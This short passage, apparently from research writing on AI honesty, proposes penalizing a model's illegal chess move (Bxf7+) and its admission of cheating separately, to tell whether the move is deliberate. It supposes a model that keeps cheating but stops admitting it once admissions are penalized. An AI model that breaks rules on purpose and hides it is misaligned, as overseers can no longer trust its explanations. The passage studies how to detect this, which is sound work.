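To test whether a model plays an illegal move deliberately, researchers would need to penalize the move and the admission that it was deliberate separately. If penalizing admissions made the model stop reporting that it had cheated, but it kept playing the illegal Bxf7+ just as often, then at least some of its explanations would depend on whether admissions were penalized. Its silence would not be evidence that the move was a mistake.
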